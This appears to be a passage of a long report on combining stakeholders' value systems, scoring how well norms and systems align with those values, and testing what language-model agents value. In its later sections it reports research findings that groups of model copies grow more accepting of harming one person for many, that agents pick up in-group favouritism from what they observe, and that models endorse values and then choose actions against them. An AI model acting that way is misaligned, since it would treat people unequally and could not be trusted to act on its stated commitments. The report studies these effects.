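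| 2 (mean) | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| ∞ (midpoint of the extremes) | 4 | 8 | 3 |

Friend 1, who gave the 7, does best under the egalitarian rule, and the other three do worse.

If we combine all the friends' ratings and weights using p = 2, car sharing scores about 4.3 and the private car about 3.5. With p = ∞, the two options tie. For every value and both options, one friend gave a 1 and another gave a 7, so every combined rating is 4. This treats the extremes equally but doesn't help the group decide, even though three of the four friends prefer car sharing.

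The word "utilitarian" can also mislead, because it more commonly means adding up how much each option benefits people. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) notes that this sum can favour small groups with strong opinions. The median does the opposite, since it stays the same however extreme the highest rating is. Another rule, the Nash product, multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. Benefits of 9 and 1 have a higher sum than benefits of 5 and 4 (10 against 9) but a lower product (9 against 20), so the Nash product favours the more equal outcome.

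### One false report

Suppose four people honestly rate an option at 3 and a fifth falsely reports 7. The median stays at 3 and the mean rises to 3.8, but the egalitarian result moves to 5. If a thousand people had reported 3 instead of four, the mean would stay close to 3, but the egalitarian result would still be 5. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single misreport can significantly affect an egalitarian consensus.

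People don't need to be malicious to exploit this. If the fifth person's honest rating is 5, reporting it gives an egalitarian result of 4, while reporting 7 gives the 5 they want. Exaggerating would gain them nothing under the median, because their honest rating is already above it.

However, a sincere 7 from an isolated resident has the same effect as a false one, and the egalitarian rule is meant to give that resident more influence. Software can't tell a sincere rating from a false one by the number alone. Designers could ask people with extreme ratings for their reasons, or compare the ratings with past choices, but these checks place an extra burden on the minority the rule is supposed to help. Liscio and colleagues call for ways to encourage honest reports and for tests of how much misreporting each step of value inference can withstand.

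### How p changes the result in real data

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on data from 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They set each country's weight for religiosity to the share of people who said religion was important in their lives, and its weight for "permissiveness" to the remaining share. Answers about divorce and same-sex parents showed how religious and non-religious people in each country judged particular actions. The researchers present this as an illustration rather than a realistic picture of European values.

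In a follow-up, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, reported these combined weights for religiosity:

| p | Equal influence for every country | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

A weight above 0.5 puts religiosity ahead of permissiveness. When countries have equal influence, religiosity always comes first, though only barely at p = 1. When influence depends on population, large countries such as Germany, France and Britain put permissiveness first, but the order reverses as p rises from 2 to 3.

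The egalitarian result of 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22). The other 32 countries have no effect on it, and neither does population. The rule also doesn't protect people whose views are extreme within their own country. A secular Georgian's views, for example, are averaged with other Georgians' views before the rule is applied.

The egalitarian rule can also leave some ratings undecided. It minimises the largest gap across all the ratings, so the other ratings can vary as long as none of their gaps exceeds it. For non-religious people's judgement of divorce, on a scale from −1 to 1, the 2022 paper gives 0.234 and the 2024 paper gives 0.159. According to the published country figures, any rating from −0.015 to 0.325 would satisfy the rule equally well. Designers who use p = ∞ therefore need a second rule to choose among these ratings.

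The follow-up also used value systems that Siebert's method had estimated for 795 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness tied with nature and landscape for first place, and the other three values tied below them. Between p = 2 and p = 10, cost-effectiveness alone ranked first. At p = ∞, all five values tied.

The participants' views on which values were relevant to which policies produced even less useful results at the extremes. The strongest link, between leadership and letting the municipality take charge, held for 45.2% of participants. Since no link reached half, the result at p = 1 was that no value was relevant to any policy. At p = ∞, every value was exactly half relevant to every policy, so only the mean preserved the differences between links.

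A decision-maker can at least see the trade-off in raising p. For the rankings of values, moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest gap between a participant and the consensus from three places to two but raised the average gap by up to 8%, which may be a good trade. For the links between values and policies, the same change halved the largest gap but made the average gap about seven times as large.

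Lera-Leri and colleagues also recommend finding the value of p at which the result is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes. That value was about 3 in the energy data. In the European data with population weights, p = 2.5 was closer to the egalitarian extreme for the judgements of actions but closer to the utilitarian one for the priorities, so designers may want to set p separately for each step.

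### Several agreements instead of one

A single consensus may represent nobody, so Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues propose letting agents form separate agreements without a central computer. Their method starts with known value systems, unlike the algorithms that group people while learning their values. Each agent sets limits on how far it will concede, one for its ratings and another for its weights.

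Two agents link up if the distance between them is within the stricter of their limits, for both ratings and weights. They then repeatedly adjust their positions, making and breaking links as the distances change. The update rule for a rating is:

xᵢ(t+1) = P[xᵢ(t) + ε × Σⱼ(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)) + α(t) × ∇uᵢ(xᵢ(t))]

An agent starts from its current position xᵢ(t), moves a little towards the agents j it is linked to, and moves a little back towards its original rating. The number ε sets the size of the move towards others. The move back depends on ∇uᵢ, the slope of the agent's utility, and on α(t), which shrinks over time so that the group can settle. P moves the result back into the permitted range if it falls outside. Weights follow the same rule, with P keeping their sum at one.

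An agent's utility falls as it moves away from its original rating, and falls faster for values it considers important:

uᵢ(x) = −((x − original rating) / (1 − weight))²

The cost of moving one point is 6.25 for friend 2, whose weight for safety is 0.6, and about 2 for friend 3, whose weight is 0.3.

This example uses only the friends' safety ratings for the private car and assumes that each friend links with anyone whose rating is less than 2.5 points away. Friends 2, 3 and 4, with ratings of 3, 3 and 1, link up, while friend 1, with a 7, stays alone. If ε is 0.2, friend 4 moves from 1 to 1.8 in the first round, and friends 2 and 3 move from 3 to 2.6. The pull back toward their original ratings has no effect in this round because everyone starts there. The three eventually settle at about 2.5, which is closer to friend 2's rating of 3 than their simple average of 2.33 is, and friend 1 stays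 at 7.

The limits are supposed to stop an agreement from moving too far from anyone's original value system, but the published rule compares agents' current positions with each other, which can let agreements move further than intended. If four people have ratings of 1, 3, 5 and 7, equal weights and a limit of 2.5, each links with their nearest neighbours, and with small enough steps all four gradually settle at 4. The people at either end have then moved 3 points, more than they agreed to. Designers could prevent this by also checking every proposed agreement against each person's starting point.

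The researchers tested the method on value systems from the energy consultation, this time for 876 participants, and on the European data. They based the limits on how far apart the value systems were:

| Limit | Groups in the energy data | Groups in the European data |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not tested |

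The strictest limits split the energy participants into one large group and many tiny ones, often of a single person. The researchers preferred the median limit, which gave an average distance between group members' weights of 0.08, compared with 0.25 when everyone was in one group. The eight groups also wanted different policies. One group ranked becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands first, and another ranked it last.

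Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues compared these agreements with the single consensus from Lera-Leri's method. In the energy data, the utilitarian consensus left some people with very low utility. The egalitarian consensus on how values relate to policies kept everyone's utility in a narrow range, from −12.33 to −8, but most people did better under the separate agreements. In the European data, using just two groups considerably reduced the range of utilities.

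This comparison favours the new method because it measures success with the same utility function that the method maximises. Smaller groups also almost always fit their members better, and a group of one fits perfectly. The results are good evidence that a single consensus hides large differences, but weaker evidence that people would accept the agreements, because nobody asked the participants how far they would concede. Every agent could also contact every other agent, so the tests don't show how well the method works when agents can contact only a few others.

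One of the two European groups was mainly eastern, but included Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. The other was mainly western and leaned towards permissiveness. The paper reports that the religious group judged divorce and same-sex parents more favourably, but the country data suggest the opposite. For example, religious Georgians rated same-sex parents at −0.71, while religious Danes rated them at 0.25. The two groups' labels were probably switched, so a designer who copied these agreements into software would give each group the other's judgements.

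### When one system has to act for everyone

Separate agreements work well when groups can have separate rules, as the two uHelp communities do. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if each group lives mostly in one place. But a travel recommender can't follow separate agreements for a town's hosts and tenants if the hosts want more visitors and the tenants want fewer.

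Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to find a consensus within each community and then combine the results. Somebody still has to decide how much influence each community gets, which is the original problem again. In the safety example, friend 1 has a rating of 7 and the other three have agreed on 2.5. The mean is 4.75 if both groups have equal influence, and about 3.6 if influence is proportional to the number of people. Equal influence protects small groups, but it also rewards people for splitting into several groups.

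Abia and colleagues propose combining value systems according to the decisions they lead to. Under this principle, which they call minimal decision divergence, the best consensus would be the one whose decisions differ least from those that people's own value systems lead to. For the four friends, it should favour car sharing, which three of them would choose, whereas the egalitarian combination of ratings produced a tie. The principle suits systems with few possible actions, but Abia and colleagues have not yet built or tested a method based on it. The principle could also favour a majority, so designers would still have to decide how heavily to count the people who disagree most.

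Even when the groups can't have separate systems, their agreements can help designers look for an option that every group finds tolerable. If there isn't one, the designers at least know which group the decision will disadvantage and can consider compensating it.

### What discussion can change

All these calculations treat people's views and the available options as fixed, but discussion can change both. *Value Deliberation* (Pigmans, 2020) describes a dispute that calculation would probably not have resolved. Heavy rain kept flooding streets and basements in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, so policymakers decided to widen the river upstream. This required land in a rural area that had no flooding problem, and nobody could force the owners to sell. Some of those involved refused to speak to each other directly, and finding an acceptable plan took more than a decade longer than it should have.

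A combined value system could have shown that the region as a whole cared about flood safety, but it would not have given the landowners a reason to cooperate. Pigmans proposes that people in such disputes discuss the values behind their positions so that they understand each other, even if they don't reach a consensus.

Pigmans tried this in two pilot workshops. Participants listed arguments for and against several policies, added two policies of their own in each workshop, and ranked the policies. They then named the values they considered relevant to each policy, discussed why these mattered, and ranked the policies again.

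In a workshop on sinking land, all six participants changed their rankings, but the group's overall order stayed the same. In a workshop on medicines in the water system, six of ten participants from a regional water board changed their first choice, and the group's favourite policy dropped to third place. One participant explained that they had first answered from the water authority's perspective and then thought about what mattered to society. Five of the six in the first workshop and eight of the ten in the second said they had gained new insights.

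These results suggest that preferences can change within a single session, so a system that combines people's first answers may be combining views they would soon revise. The results don't show that talking about values caused the change, because no comparison group discussed the policies without mentioning values. People might have changed their rankings simply because they had more time to think. The participants in each workshop were also connected to the same organisation, which is a much easier setting than a meeting between farmers and city officials who don't speak to each other.

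Discussion is particularly useful when people disagree over meaning. If friend 2 asked friend 3 why car sharing gives her more power, they might find that they were using "power" with two different meanings. They could then split the value in two and weight each part separately. Or friend 3 might mention something friend 2 had overlooked, and he might change his rating. The 2017 model by Pigmans and colleagues assumes that people's underlying values stay the same throughout a decision process, but it allows their interpretations and preferred policies to change.

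Abia and colleagues point out that discussion also has serious weaknesses. It takes time, its result depends on who attends, and the same people might reach a different result on another day. Confident speakers may dominate, pressure to agree may silence dissent, and groups can talk themselves into more extreme positions. A calculation is faster and always gives the same result for the same inputs.

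Discussion and arithmetic work well together. Even when people fail to agree, discussing a problem can help them agree on what the dispute is about, which makes their answers easier to combine. Abia and colleagues mention the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. This keeps some of the benefits of discussion while making it harder for one person to dominate. In Pigmans's workshops, the researchers also used a points system to turn individual rankings into a group ranking.

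### Who should choose p

Mathematics can show what each value of p does, but not which one is right. *A Story of Consistency* (2023) derives the utilitarian and egalitarian principles from two sets of basic conditions. The sets share four conditions, including that it makes no difference who holds which view, and differ only in their version of a fifth, about consistency. Someone who accepts the four shared conditions therefore still has to make a moral choice between the principles.

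Abia and colleagues leave the choice of p to the decision-maker, but recommend p = 1 when people's views are similar and p = ∞ when a decision matters greatly to a minority, such as whether a city replaces stairs with ramps. An intermediate value could help when wealthier residents are more likely to take part. They also suggest that an organiser could choose p = 1 to limit the influence of a small group that only wants to undermine the process. But an organiser could also use p = 1 to sideline a minority with a legitimate complaint, which is a good reason not to let organisers choose p on their own.

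Stakeholders could choose the principle for combining their priorities themselves. Liscio and colleagues imagine participants asking to switch from a utilitarian to an egalitarian setting, but acknowledge that people may disagree about the principle. Lera-Leri and colleagues hope to let each person choose their own p, the parameter that sets the principle, but combining those choices requires another rule, which someone must also choose.

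Stakeholders would find it easier to agree on p before they know which setting favours them, as with Rawls's veil of ignorance. Designers could help by presenting invented cases, like the five ratings above, instead of asking people to choose a number. Once they have the real data, designers should calculate the result for several values of p. If the system would make the same decision under all of them, nobody needs to choose among them. If the decision changes, as the order of religiosity and permissiveness did between p = 2 and p = 3, a body accountable to the affected people should make the choice and publish its reasons, along with the results it rejected.

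## Measuring how far a whole system matches its stakeholders' values

Once designers have decided whose priorities count and how much, they can build the system and check whether it behaves accordingly. Similarly, a newcomer wants to know how well an existing system would serve their own priorities. Both need a way to measure value alignment.

### A score for alignment

Osman and d’Inverno propose a score that uses their value taxonomies. For each property, they multiply how well the system satisfies it by how important it is to the community. They add up the results and divide by the number of properties:

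alignment = Σ (importance × satisfaction) / (number of properties)

In their example, a mutual-aid community grounds fairness in two properties. The system satisfies balanced give and take to a degree of 0.5 and an even division of work to a degree of 0.9. The importance of these properties is 1 and 0.5, so the score is:

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

Even a perfect system would score only (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, so this score is not as poor as it looks. The highest possible score is the average importance of the properties, which differs between communities. Suppose a second community gives both properties an importance of 0.4, and its system satisfies both completely. It would score 0.4, less than the flawed system in the first community. A newcomer who relied on these scores would join the first community, even though the second community's system better upholds its members' values.

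Dividing by the total importance instead solves the problem. The first community's score becomes 0.95 / 1.5 = 0.63 and the second's becomes 1, which is the maximum for both. Dividing by total importance also stops irrelevant properties from lowering the score. If the first community's taxonomy had a third property with an importance of 0, counting it would reduce the original score to 0.95 / 3 = 0.32, but the corrected score would still be 0.63.

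Within one community, both formulas rank competing systems in the same order, so designers who only want to choose between two versions of an app can use either. The flaw matters when designers compare communities or when a community changes its weights.

When some importance values are negative, meaning that stakeholders oppose a property, the divisor should be the sum of the absolute values. Designers also have to choose a scale for satisfaction, because Osman and d'Inverno describe it as running from 0 to 1, but their formulas for individual properties give values from −1 to 1. If a community gives a property an importance of −1, a system that avoids it completely scores 0 on the first scale and 1 on the second.

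The example simply assumes the satisfaction figures. In practice, somebody has to observe the system or build a model of how it behaves.

### Scoring norms by their outcomes

Designers often can't inspect the agents in a multi-agent system, because other people built them. But designers usually control the system's norms, so researchers have looked for ways to score those. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, ask whether a norm moves the world towards states that people prefer.

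A state is a description of the world at one moment, such as how much money everyone has. For a given person and value, a preference is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much better or worse one state is than the one before it. A norm changes which states follow from people's actions, as when a 20% income tax leaves everyone with less money after payday. The norm's alignment is the average preference per step over all possible sequences of states. There are usually too many sequences to calculate, so software samples some at random.

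Sierra and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They compared three norms:

| Norm | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6 points each | 9 for the defector, 0 for the other | 3 each |
| Incremental tax | 3 each | 4 and 0 | 3 each |
| Flat tax of one third | 4 each | 6 and 0 | 2 each |

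They also wrote four definitions of equality, ranging from strong support for equal gains to caring only about one's own gains. For each combination, they sampled 20,000 ten-round games with random moves. In some versions, one player had to cooperate every round or defect every round.

For a strong supporter of equality, the incremental tax was best in all of these restricted versions. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because it reduces both players' gains by the same proportion. For someone who cared only about their own gain, no tax was always best or tied for best. When both players could make either move, all three norms tied under every definition.

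The formulas need testing on invented cases, as the properties in a taxonomy do. One definition is supposed to favour personal gain only if equality doesn't fall. But if both players have 10 points and the first gains 9 while the second gains nothing, its formula still gives the first player a preference of 9 / (2 × 19), or about 0.24, for the unequal state.

The definition for strong supporters of equality has a less obvious limitation. Each step's score is the inequality before it minus the inequality after it, so the total is just the inequality at the start minus the inequality at the end. A society that went through a long period of extreme inequality could score as well as one that never did.

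Because the players move at random, the norms also can't change how anyone behaves, which is usually the point of a norm. Under all three norms, a player who wants only points does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two such players would gain equally in every round under any of the norms, and the incremental tax would lose its advantage.

### Searching for the best norms

Software that can score norms can also search for the ones that score best. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) does this in a simulated society of 200 agents, ten of whom always try to evade taxes. Each agent starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100. At every step, the software divides the agents into five equal groups by wealth, collects taxes into a common fund, increases the fund by 5% and pays it all back out.

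The norms have 12 adjustable numbers. Five are tax rates, one for each wealth group, and five are the groups' shares of the fund. The other two are the fine and the chance of catching an evader, which can't exceed 50%.

Montes and Sierra measured two values after ten steps:

- **Equality** is 1 − 2 × the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth.
- **Fairness** is 2 × the share of evaders who are in the poorest group − 1. It is 1 if all ten evaders end up there.

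A genetic algorithm searched for sets of norms by starting with random sets, combining the highest-scoring ones and repeating the process. It estimated each set's score from 500 simulated runs. Separate searches maximised equality, fairness, the product of the two, and the lower of the two.

| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no taxes or fines) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
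| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Equality × fairness | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms for equality taxed every group at 20–35% and reduced the Gini index from 0.33 to about 0.03. Nobody was much richer than anyone else, but most of the evaders became the richest people in the society.

The norms for fairness put about 96% of the evaders in the poorest group, partly by taxing the richer groups heavily and giving the poorest group only 2% of the fund, so that anyone who fell into it had little chance of recovering. That group always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members had paid all their taxes, but the fairness measure doesn't count them. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that these norms impoverished many law-abiding agents, which a newcomer would be unlikely to expect from a fairness score of 0.93.

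The last two rows of the table show a choice similar to the one between utilitarian and egalitarian ways of combining people's priorities. Compared with maximising the product, maximising the lower score raises equality by 0.03 but reduces fairness by 0.14. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) instead treats each value as a separate goal of the search and lets different groups of agents hold different values.

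Designers can also measure how much each norm contributes to a score. Montes and Sierra used the Shapley value, which averages how much a norm adds to the score over every possible order of introducing the norms. The norms for equality improved the score by 0.61 compared with no taxes or fines, and tax collection contributed 0.50 of that 0.61. For fairness, the payments from the fund, the chance of being caught and the fine each contributed between 0.42 and 0.46. Designers could use these figures to simplify the rules while keeping the norms that a value depends on.

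Montes and Sierra call these norms optimal, but they set the algorithm to stop once it found a score above 0.9, so better norms for equality and for fairness may exist. The simulated evaders also never change their behaviour, however large the fine, because Montes and Sierra wanted to keep the example simple. They expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason and on the mix of agents in the society.

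### When a good average hides a badly served group

A system can also be aligned in the sense that it ranks possible outcomes as its stakeholders would. Besides discordance, the share of pairs that two rankings order differently, designers can measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, list among the usual measures for comparing a model's judgements with people's. For rankings without ties, the formula is:

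ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of outcomes, and d is the difference between an outcome's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose the travel recommender ranks four plans for a town, from the most visitors to the fewest. A café owner would swap only the first two plans, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. A tenant who fears rising rents ranks the plans in the reverse order, so ρ = −1.

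Two towns have ten residents each. In the first, nine residents rank the plans exactly as the recommender does and the tenth ranks them in reverse. In the second, all ten have the same ranking as the café owner. The average correlation is 0.8 in both towns. The first town looks better on average discordance, at 10% compared with 17%, although one of its residents disagrees with the recommender about every pair of plans.

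Sierra and colleagues suggest a plain average as one way to combine a group's preferences, but an average can hide one person's strong objection to a norm. If nine people slightly prefer the norm's results, at 0.2 each, and one person strongly dislikes them, at −1, the average is 0.08, so the norm still counts as aligned with the group's values.

Designers should therefore report a separate result for each group of stakeholders and highlight the lowest. Osman and d'Inverno's score makes this possible because it can compare a system's behaviour with anyone's taxonomy. In their mutual-aid example, the corrected score was 0.63 for the whole community, but it would be 0.5 for a member who cared only about give and take, and 0.9 for one who cared only about the division of work. This method works only for groups that the designers think to separate. If they group tenants and homeowners together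 as "residents", averaging could again hide the tenants' objections.

Rank correlation also gives every position in the ranking the same weight. Someone who would swap the last two plans gets the same 0.8 as the café owner. If the town carries out only one plan, that person gets their first choice and the café owner doesn't.

### Why testing agents one by one is not enough

Testing each agent's values and combining the results can fail to capture the values of the whole system. In the tax simulation, the agents behaved in the same way throughout, yet the society became highly equal under one set of norms and pushed nearly all the evaders into poverty under another. Tests of the agents alone could not have predicted which would happen.

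Agents can also produce a bad result together even when each acts reasonably. In the rental system, any one landlord could defend having their agent choose the applicant who has been in their job longest, as a way to ensure reliable rent. But if every landlord's agent does this, someone who has just started work may be unable to rent anywhere in town, and the system fails to provide equal access to housing. Zeng and colleagues make the general point that agents with aligned values can still form a system that isn't aligned, because their individual interests may conflict with the collective goal.

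Language models complicate the measurement further, because an agent's judgements can change when it talks to others. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave moral dilemmas to six models. Each model first rated on its own how acceptable an action was, from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement, after which each copy gave a final rating in private.

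The groups rated it more acceptable than single models did to harm one person directly for the benefit of many, such as by pushing someone to their death to save five others. In these "personal" dilemmas, the odds of a rating above any given level were about 1.8 times as high for groups as for single models. Ratings didn't change significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, such as flipping a switch to divert a danger towards one person. All six models showed the shift, though it was significant for GPT-4.1 only in groups of three. Since the members of each group were copies of one model, the shift can't have come from a member with unusual values.

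Human groups show a similar shift, and one study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite found that it came entirely from greater attention to consequences. The explanation for the models is less clear. The paper reports that, across all models, groups showed more impartial concern for everyone's welfare, but its results for individual models suggest the opposite, with a significant fall in three and no significant change in the others. Acceptance of harming someone as a means to an end rose in five of the six models. The difference matters because a hospital might welcome more impartial agents but not agents more willing to sacrifice a patient.

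The solo models did not have six rounds to reconsider, so longer reasoning may account for some of the shift. The study didn't test groups of different models, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

The wording of the prompts may also matter. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examined a claim that a reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. In the trolley dilemma, GPT-4o seemed reluctant to sacrifice one person to save several because the question "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals. When Himmelreich asked whether the action was morally permissible, all four models in the study gave utilitarian answers. Designers who compare an agent's judgements alone and in a group should therefore use several wordings in both conditions.

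*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) uses two measures to compare a group of agents with the model they run on. Researchers ask both the same yes-or-no questions. The match rate is the share of questions on which the group's majority agrees with the model. The Brier score is the average of (y − p)², where y is 1 if the model answers yes and 0 if it answers no, and p is the share of agents who answer yes. If the model and three of five agents answer yes, the majority matches, but the squared difference for that question is 0.16. It would be 0 if all five agents answered yes. The Brier score can reveal a shift too small to change the majority.

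### What agents learn from each other

Agents may also copy behaviour they see around them. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) placed language-model agents in about 4,400 small societies and gave them arbitrary group labels. The agents played ten rounds of a point-sharing game, then made separate test decisions. Chen used 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

Earlier studies had found that a group label alone made agents favour their own group. Chen found that this large effect appeared only when agents lost nothing by giving points away, and shrank sharply when they could keep the points for themselves. Favouritism depended instead on how the agents had seen group members treat each other. In a further test with scripted histories, it almost disappeared when agents had seen equal treatment, and reversed when they had seen their own group favour the other group. This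 held for all 15 models in that test.

For the rental system, this suggests that an agent could treat all applicants equally in a test but start to decline outsiders after seeing other agents do so. Giving agents reliable references for each applicant might help, because the stronger models relied on an individual's record when it conflicted with the group's behaviour. Nobody has tested this with rental decisions, which are more complicated than sharing points.

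### Roles and organisation

Designers can give agents different roles in the hope that they will correct each other. Zeng and colleagues, who reviewed more than 200 publications, describe systems in which one agent makes a plan, another checks its safety and a third acts as a user. In other systems, agents criticise each other's answers until a referee or a majority vote decides. In some, supervisors correct the agents below them.

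Zeng and colleagues report that debate can reduce false statements and that hierarchies can improve performance. This is mostly evidence about accuracy, and a system can be accurate without weighing values as its stakeholders would. If discussion makes agents more willing to accept harm, adding debate to catch factual errors might also move the system's moral judgements further from its stakeholders'. Having agents answer separately and then vote would avoid the discussion but lose the criticism that catches mistakes. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding dissenting agents but did not test this.

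Roles also affect how much each agent's values matter. If a supervisor can overrule ten other agents, its values may largely determine what the system does, and an average of all 11 agents' values would be misleading. Designers can check how much the supervisor's values matter by running the same cases with different models in that role.

Ready-made tests are of limited help. Zeng and colleagues list 43 open datasets for aligning models with values or evaluating their alignment, and classify only two as covering values at the level of a particular organisation. Designers will therefore usually have to write their own test cases and run them on the complete system, with the roles, norms and instructions it will have in use.

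### Repeating the measurement

A system that matches its stakeholders' values may not keep doing so. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, describe a system as in equilibrium when its members' values and its norms align. The system can lose this equilibrium as people join or leave and as their values and the norms evolve. Ajmeri and colleagues propose restoring it by refining the norms and influencing the members' values.

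This means a rising score can have very different causes. In the first of the two towns above, the recommender cannot raise the average correlation from 0.8 to 1 by changing to suit the tenth resident, because that resident's ranking is the opposite of the other nine's. But the average would rise to 1 if that resident stopped objecting or could no longer afford to live there. Designers who repeat the measurement should therefore record who has left and why, and survey former members as well as current ones.

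## Testing what language-model agents value and how users perceive it

Many agents in a new system will run on a commercial language model, so they will already have the values its developer trained into it. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and developers also train models to follow written lists of principles, often called constitutions. The system's tenants, hosts or patients usually did not help write these lists, so designers need to compare a model's values with the ones their stakeholders chose before giving it a role.

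Researchers can ask a language-model agent what it values and check whether it acts accordingly, judge its behaviour against a written set of values, or ask users how well it seems to share their values.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Asking a model about its values is easy, but the answers are useful only if they predict what the model does. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tests this with a framework called ValueActionLens. It covers 56 values from Schwartz's theory, such as loyalty and social power, in settings that pair one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. In the first task, a model states how much it agrees with a value in a given setting. In the second, it chooses between two actions, one that expresses the value and one that goes against it. A language model wrote the 14,784 actions, and people checked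 a sample. The researchers used eight wordings of each task and averaged the results.

They tested seven models and measured how well the two tasks matched with an alignment rate, which is an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (disagreed both times) / (2 × (disagreed both times) + mismatches)

The average rate ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3, and they call the gaps alarming. Yet by their own counts, only 14–19% of each model's 7,392 answer pairs were mismatched.

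Both figures can be right. Suppose a model agrees both times in 75 cases out of 100, disagrees both times in 10, and gives mismatched answers in 15. Its answers match 85% of the time, but its F1 score is 20 / 35 = 0.57 because it ignores the 75 cases where the model agreed both times. The 85% also makes the model look more consistent than it is. If the mismatches split evenly between the two directions, a model that agreed equally often but at random would still give matching answers about 71% of the time. Designers who run such a test should report both numbers.

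Some of the mismatches may come from how the actions are labelled rather than from the models. In one example, a model disagreed with social power at work in India, then chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. The dataset counts this as endorsing social power, but many people would call it ordinary management. Annotators from the relevant cultures judged 88% of a sample of 90 actions correct, which leaves 12% with doubtful labels, a large share compared with the 14–19% gap.

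The direction of the mismatches differed between models. GPT-3.5-turbo had 1,421 mismatches, and in 1,385 of them it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 had 1,106, and in 903 of them it endorsed a value and then chose the action against it. In the rental system, it would be worrying if an agent endorsed equal treatment and then acted against it, or if it rejected loyalty to one's own group and then acted on it.

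Reducing every answer to "agree" or "disagree" hides how strong it was, so the researchers also calculated an alignment distance, the absolute difference between the two answers on a common scale. For GPT-4o-mini, this distance was small for most values but large for a few, such as "independent" and "choosing own goals". The results also varied by country. "Choosing own goals" had the model's largest distance in the Philippines but a small one in the United States, and its alignment rate was 0.47 for the Philippines and 0.67 for the United States. A designer should therefore test a model in the setting where it will work.

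One of the researchers also read 7,106 mismatched examples and classified 480 of them as potentially harmful, 334 of those as discrimination. This is only one person's judgement, but it suggests that most mismatches are harmless and that designers should concentrate on finding the few that aren't.

### Whether reasoning closes the gap

One remedy is to have the model reason about its values before it acts. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* tested this with 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for advice. A model first stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote one reply immediately and another after four steps of written reasoning. The detector built on GPT-4.1 models identified the values in each reply.

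The alignment rate in this study is the average F1 score for the three possible positions on a value. On a shared set of 500 scenarios, the results were:

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Reasoning lowered the rate for three of the four models. The researchers call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that appeals to principles the final reply doesn't follow.

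The effect is real but small, as the alignment distance shows. The researchers coded each position as 1, 0 or −1 and calculated:

distance = Σ |stated position − position in the reply| / 20

Across all the scenarios, GPT-4o's distance was 0.169 without reasoning and 0.179 with it. Multiplying by 20, the largest possible total for ten values, gives 3.4 and 3.6 steps. A typical reply might therefore leave out three or four values that the model had said it would encourage. Reasoning increased the distance by only a fifth of a step.

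A model can lose points for staying on the subject, because the measure treats a value that a reply never mentions as a neutral position. For example, someone who asks how to word an apology may not need advice that encourages security. The detector's mistakes also lower the rate, even for a perfectly consistent model.

The finding may not apply to current models either. GPT-4o is an old model, and the Llama and Qwen models are small. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four, was the only one that improved. The models also reasoned by following a fixed four-step prompt, which differs from the longer reasoning that developers now train models to do.

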